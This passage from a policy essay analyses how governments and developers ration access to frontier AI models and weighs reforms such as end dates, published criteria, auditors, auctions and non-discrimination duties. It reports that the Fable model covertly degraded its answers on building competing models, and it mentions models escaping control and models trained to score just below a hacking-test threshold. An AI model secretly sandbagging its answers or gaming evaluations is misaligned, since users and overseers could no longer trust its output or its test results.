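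Four cases from one country are too few to prove which condition matters most, especially when several usually occur together. The bomb had a physical bottleneck, a strict statute and almost no private market, so we can't tell which of these the government could have done without. But the cases suggest that making a rationed technology or resource more valuable mainly leads to disputes over who gets how much, and threatens the restriction itself when outsiders can get an equivalent elsewhere.

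### How well the comparisons fit AI

While frontier models stay with their developers, the scarce chips and data centres that run them are a physical bottleneck. But a finished model is a computer file. If someone steals or publishes it, controlling it becomes much more like controlling encryption software, though running it still requires chips.

Chips are also harder to control than plutonium. Plutonium has few civilian uses, and the government owned the American supply from the beginning. Companies worldwide use advanced chips for ordinary business, and the next administration dropped the export quotas that the Biden administration tried to place on them. Much of the knowledge needed to train large models is also public, as with the hydrogen bomb, so someone with enough chips can rediscover a lot of the rest.

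The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 also came before there was a nuclear industry to oppose it. A comparable government monopoly on frontier models would take away a large existing business, so companies and their customers would have far more reason to resist it than American industry had in 1946.

The voluntary oil quotas are a closer match for the June executive order, which also relies on cooperation, but the AI scheme is in less danger than the comparison suggests. The government had to persuade many oil importers, and most had little to fear from ignoring it. It can talk to every leading AI developer in one meeting, and all of them have seen what happened to Fable. AI developers would be more like the oil importers if many new ones caught up and had no relationship with Washington to protect.

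Catching up is also faster in AI. Britain needed six years to test an atomic bomb, while open-weight models have usually trailed the best American ones by only a few months. A company left off a list can use one of these, or an older American model, for most work. For the few tasks that only the best models can do, such as some attacks on web browsers, it is closer to an oil refiner without a quota and will probably ask officials to add it to the list. A bank might use a substitute for most of its work and still ask for access to the best models.

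But AI rationing may not need to last as long as these older schemes. The encryption rules had to keep strong products from foreigners for years, and they failed as alternatives spread. A list that gives hospitals and power companies a two-month head start has to hold only for that long. A developer that is six months behind cannot supply an equivalent model in that time, so an excluded company can lobby or wait, but it cannot easily get one from another developer.

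## Rules that might hold better

Reformers can give excluded companies less to fight over, for example by limiting a head start to a few weeks or months. They can also reduce officials' discretion, strengthen the defence of a rule, or make sure that a company that broke the rule and won a lasting lead could still be penalised. Most current proposals do one or two of these things, often because their sponsors wanted to solve another problem, such as dangerous models or unfair competition.

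### An end date for exclusive access

The June executive order sets no limit on how long selected partners may have a model to themselves. A rule could require the developer to offer the model to everyone after, say, 30 days.

Suppose a model stays six months ahead of anything else on sale, and officials let 100 companies use it first. Access is worth $10 million a month to a company while most of its competitors lack it. A company left off the list needs two weeks of lobbying to get on. If the list lasts 30 days, the company has about two weeks of early access left, worth $5 million. If the list has no end date, it has five and a half months of the model's lead left, worth $55 million. As in an earlier example, officials put a fixed $10 million of effort into defending the list. The developer earns $100 million a month from the listed companies but would earn $1 billion a month from general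 sale.

| | 30-day list | Indefinite exclusivity |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a place won after two weeks | $5m | $55m |
| What an excluded company spends to get it | Nothing | $13m |
| Its chance of success | None | 57% |
| Developer's lost sales | $0.9bn | $5.4bn |

No one challenges the short list because a place on it is worth less than the effort officials put into defending it. But the deadline gives the listed companies a reason to lobby, since each would gain another $50 million if officials extended its exclusivity to the full six months. Together the 100 companies would gain $5 billion, slightly more than the $4.5 billion the developer would lose. If each side's chance of winning equalled its share of the total spending, the companies would have a 53% chance of getting the extension if they lobbied as one, but about a 1% chance if each left the work to the others. They could also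 pay the developer to keep everyone else out, so the deadline has to bind the developer as well as the government.

Thirty days may also be too short for the defenders the list is meant to help. The Stimson Center points out that the systems for repairing software often can't keep up with the flaws people already report. A hospital halfway through its repairs on day 30 has a good reason to ask for more time, and other companies on the list will ask too, for weaker reasons.

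Short head starts could add up if releases are frequent. Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least six frontier models between June and early December. If each had gone first to the same 100 companies for 30 days, those companies would have been ahead of everyone else for much of that period.

### Published criteria, deadlines and appeals

Officials could publish the conditions for early access, answer every application by a fixed date, give reasons for a refusal and let the company appeal to someone else. The 28 organisations that wrote to President Trump in September wanted him to publish the framework, which would be a first step. A company that plainly doesn't qualify under published conditions has little reason to lobby the official who reads its application. A written refusal would also give an excluded bank the evidence it would need in court.

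The deadlines for decisions and appeals have to be very short. In a 30-day scheme, a company that waits ten days for an answer and ten more for an appeal gets only ten days of early access even if it wins. Officials could treat an application as approved if they haven't answered it within five days, so that a short-staffed office couldn't exclude anyone by doing nothing. Automatic approval would be reckless for a model that is very good at hacking unless the developer still vetted each customer.

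Publishing criteria shifts lobbying to their wording, as happened with the formulas for oil import quotas. If "critical infrastructure" includes payment systems, a retailer with a small payments business has a reason to apply. Officials can also withdraw criteria they adopted on their own, as the Commerce Department did with the country tiers for AI chips.

### Putting the rules into law

Congress could make the rules harder to withdraw. The main bill before it is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It requires outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices, and its licensing provisions apply to those evaluators. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. An online review, *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet*, judged it the best-drafted federal AI bill so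 far. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, the draft required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years.

An older model bill from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, went much further. Mowshowitz's *RTFB* lists its main provisions, including a new agency called the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, monitoring of AI hardware, civil and criminal penalties, and emergency powers. This bill comes closest to making punishment effective against a developer with a runaway lead. Such a developer could pay almost any fine, but it would still need chips, and an agency that could track the chips and stop their use would keep some control over it.

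A law that strict looks unlikely to pass soon. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) warns of a potentially chilly response from the White House, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state AI bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. A federal law might therefore require little more than the companies already do, but it would still stop a commerce secretary from changing the rules by letter.

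### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic has been circulating a bill of its own, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes the main terms:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
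- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court. No other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Outside evaluators would register with Commerce and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.
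- The law would override some state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child-safety or civil-rights laws.

According to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026), the court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public.

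The draft would reduce officials' discretion more than any of the other proposals and make a competitor's warning much less effective. On the public evidence about the Fable bypass, Lutnick would have struggled to convince a judge that a billion-dollar cyberattack was imminent, and Anthropic would have had a chance to answer him.

Critics think the bar is far too high. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale. In the earlier example of a competitor's report, officials did best by withdrawing a model once the chance of a serious flaw exceeded one in eight. If a judge acted only when a flaw was more likely than not, a model with a 30% chance of doing $4 billion of harm would stay on sale. Leaving it there would do $1.2 billion of harm on average, more than twice the $500 million cost of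 withdrawing it.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, objects to the lack of standards for evaluators. He expects evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Hashim objects that the draft would never let Commerce set such standards or define a safe model, and would override the states that might. But he thinks the draft's provisions on companies' security, models that escape control and automated AI research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

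In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) wants the government to take a model down first and argue about it afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. He also takes the potential for abuse seriously and thinks officials handled Fable terribly, so he proposes a formal emergency procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

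TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that Anthropic at first defended the draft as a set of "sensible policies". Within days its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had held in June that state rules should stay unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as Anthropic's own proposals, so the critics were partly holding the company to its own position. Cimino defended the role of the courts, saying that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, but he agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He said the damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to revisit them.

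Cimino also said that the draft would not replace export controls or the government's other national security powers. If he is right, the draft has a large gap, because Lutnick used export controls to remove Fable. An official who expected to lose in court could use them again, and a competitor that wanted a model blocked could lobby that official to do so. The ban on suspensions by other agencies might not help, since Commerce itself runs the export controls.

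The October text may no longer be the company's position. On 30 November its chief executive published new principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

### Outside auditors

Six companies have agreed under the September Accord to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Auditors could settle factual disputes that would otherwise be won by whoever has the best access to officials, although they don't choose a developer's customers. If an auditor had already measured how much Fable's safeguards could prevent, the government could have checked Amazon's report against the results before acting.

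Auditors could also strengthen the threat of punishment. An auditor inside the company might notice in time that an unreleased model could bring a permanent lead, but it would need a duty to tell the government.

The arrangement is weak because each company picks its own auditor, under a promise with no legal force. If a thorough audit delays a release by 14 days and a superficial one by two, a developer that earns $1 billion a month from a new model gains $400 million by choosing the superficial audit, far more than any audit fee. An agency could remove this temptation by assigning the auditors and paying them from a levy on all developers.

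### Selling early access and paying those who wait

The government could auction early access, as it does radio spectrum. The winner would gain only the difference between what access is worth to it and what it paid. A company that values a month of early access at $10 million and pays $8 million gains $2 million. If officials gave that access away, the company would gain the full $10 million, so it would have much more reason to fight for it.

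But banks would outbid hospitals, which would defeat the purpose of a head start for defenders. Officials could reserve free places for hospitals and water companies. A free place would save its holder $8 million, so other companies would lobby to qualify.

An auction also gives the seller a reason to keep access scarce. A government that earned $800 million from a 30-day list of 100 companies could expect more from a 60-day list. The Trump administration has already taken a share of the revenue from chip sales to China, so this is a realistic worry. If the developer kept the money instead, it would have the same incentive.

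The proceeds could go to the companies that have to wait. The $800 million would give $4 million each to 200 excluded competitors, which might be enough to keep them from fighting a list that costs each of them $10 million. Split among 10,000 companies, it would be only $80,000 each. Many companies would claim to be waiting for a model they had no plans to use, much like the speculators in the mobile phone licence lotteries.

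Anthropic's June proposals for sharing the gains from AI mostly concern workers and the public. They include capital accounts, wage insurance, tax incentives and a larger safety net, but leave the funding for later debate, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Such measures might make voters more willing to accept that only a few organizations get the most powerful models, but they would not help a bank whose competitor got the model first.

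### Leaving the choice to developers

The government could also let developers decide who gets access to their models. According to *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute favours "permissionless innovation", under which the government would enforce existing laws and help the industry regulate itself. Developers know their models better than officials do, and a customer that one developer refuses can try another.

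But developers have their own competitors to keep out. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, describes the case of Windsurf, a start-up whose coding assistant ran by default on a version of Anthropic's Claude. By April 2025 Windsurf had annual revenue of about $100 million, and in May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy it for about $3 billion. Less than a month later, Anthropic, which was selling a competing product called Claude Code, told Windsurf that it would lose its direct access to Claude models within five days. A spokesperson said Anthropic was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships", while Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, said "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Some of Windsurf's users left for competing products.

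OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf later offered Claude again. In January 2026, according to press reports, Anthropic went further and restricted its competitor xAI's use of Claude through another coding tool, Cursor, which was itself an Anthropic customer.

Fable 5's hidden limit on help with building competing models was also private rationing. According to the model's technical documentation, which Stratechery quotes, Fable would openly pass risky requests about subjects such as hacking to an older model. Fable itself would answer requests about building frontier models, but Anthropic would secretly make the answers worse, for example by rewriting the user's prompt or slightly changing the model's internal workings. Anthropic ended the secrecy on 11 June, two days after the release, according to the Stimson Center (which mistakes the limit for a safeguard against distillation).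 Fable would now pass these requests to Claude Opus 4.8 as well, and tell the user.

Private rationing therefore causes much the same disputes as government rationing. Organisations lobbied Anthropic for access to Mythos as they might lobby an agency, and AI researchers protested until it changed Fable. Anthropic could shut out a competitor without persuading a regulator, and Windsurf had no official to appeal to. The protest over Fable succeeded within two days, perhaps because the change did Anthropic little harm and unhappy customers could go elsewhere. A company would have less influence if it needed an ability that only one model has. Stanton reports that Amodei himself warned in his November essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

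### A duty to treat customers alike

Ramzanali and Rajan want Congress to ban "any unjust or unreasonable discrimination" by model providers among similarly situated customers. They took the wording from the Communications Act of 1934, which imposes a similar duty on telephone companies. Their sample law covers prices, access, speed and the versions of a model that a customer can use. A provider could still sell different levels of service at different prices. But it could not give its own affiliates first access to scarce computing power, or use a customer's private business information to compete with that customer. It would also have to publish its policies on refusing service and who gets priority.

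Ramzanali made the case again in May with Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, in the Brookings Institution commentary *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026). They note that the European Union's Digital Markets Act already contains similar bans, though the European Commission recently decided not to extend the act to generative AI.

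The duty would shrink the prize by stopping a developer from selling a model to one bank but not to a similar bank. It would probably have prevented Fable's hidden restriction too. Ramzanali and Rajan think it would also have protected Windsurf, but that is less certain. Anthropic could have argued that a company about to join OpenAI was not in the same situation as its other customers. Windsurf would also have needed a ruling within days, and lawsuits usually take months.

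The exceptions are a bigger weakness. Under the sample law, a provider could refuse any company that the federal government had identified as a national security, intelligence or law enforcement risk. Officials could therefore still exclude a company by putting it on a list, so the duty would restrain developers but not the government. One exception also contains a drafting slip. As worded, the law does not require providers to protect against malicious activity, but the intended meaning was presumably that it does not prevent them from doing so. A developer that restricts a model like Mythos to vetted security teams would need that permission stated explicitly.

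### Predictable rules and new dangers

Rules that are easy to predict are also easier to get around. If the government reviewed only models that scored above a published threshold on a hacking test, a developer could train its model to score just below it. Officials can reduce this problem by publishing the procedure but keeping the test questions secret.

Rules are harder to write for dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Anthropic's draft names three sources of risk. These three would not clearly cover a new way of breaking encryption, which worried intelligence officials this autumn, because a mathematical method is not in itself a cyberattack. Congress could add a fourth source, but that might take years. Winter and Bullock give the example of a 1992 law on home taping, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as it passed.

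Winter and Bullock would put off detailed rules, because regulations tend to stay in place long after they stop making sense. They want governments to spend almost unlimited sums on expert staff, better information and flexible legal powers, so that officials can act well once a danger is clear. This would fix the shortage of expertise that weakened the government's defence of its decisions in mid-2026. But flexible powers give officials more discretion, which gives companies more to lobby over.

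A government could use fixed rules for early access and keep a flexible power for emergencies. Published criteria and an end date suit early access because the organisations that most need a head start, such as hospitals and power companies, change little from one model to the next. In an emergency, officials could immediately hold back any model for 14 days, after which the hold would lapse unless a judge extended it. This would allow the quick takedown that Mowshowitz wants and still give the developer a hearing soon afterwards.

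Competitors would still have a reason to trigger the emergency power. For the weaker developer in the earlier example, a 14-day hold on its rival's new model would be worth about $230 million, compared with $1 billion for a two-month delay. Officials would therefore need enough technical staff to test a competitor's warning before acting on it.
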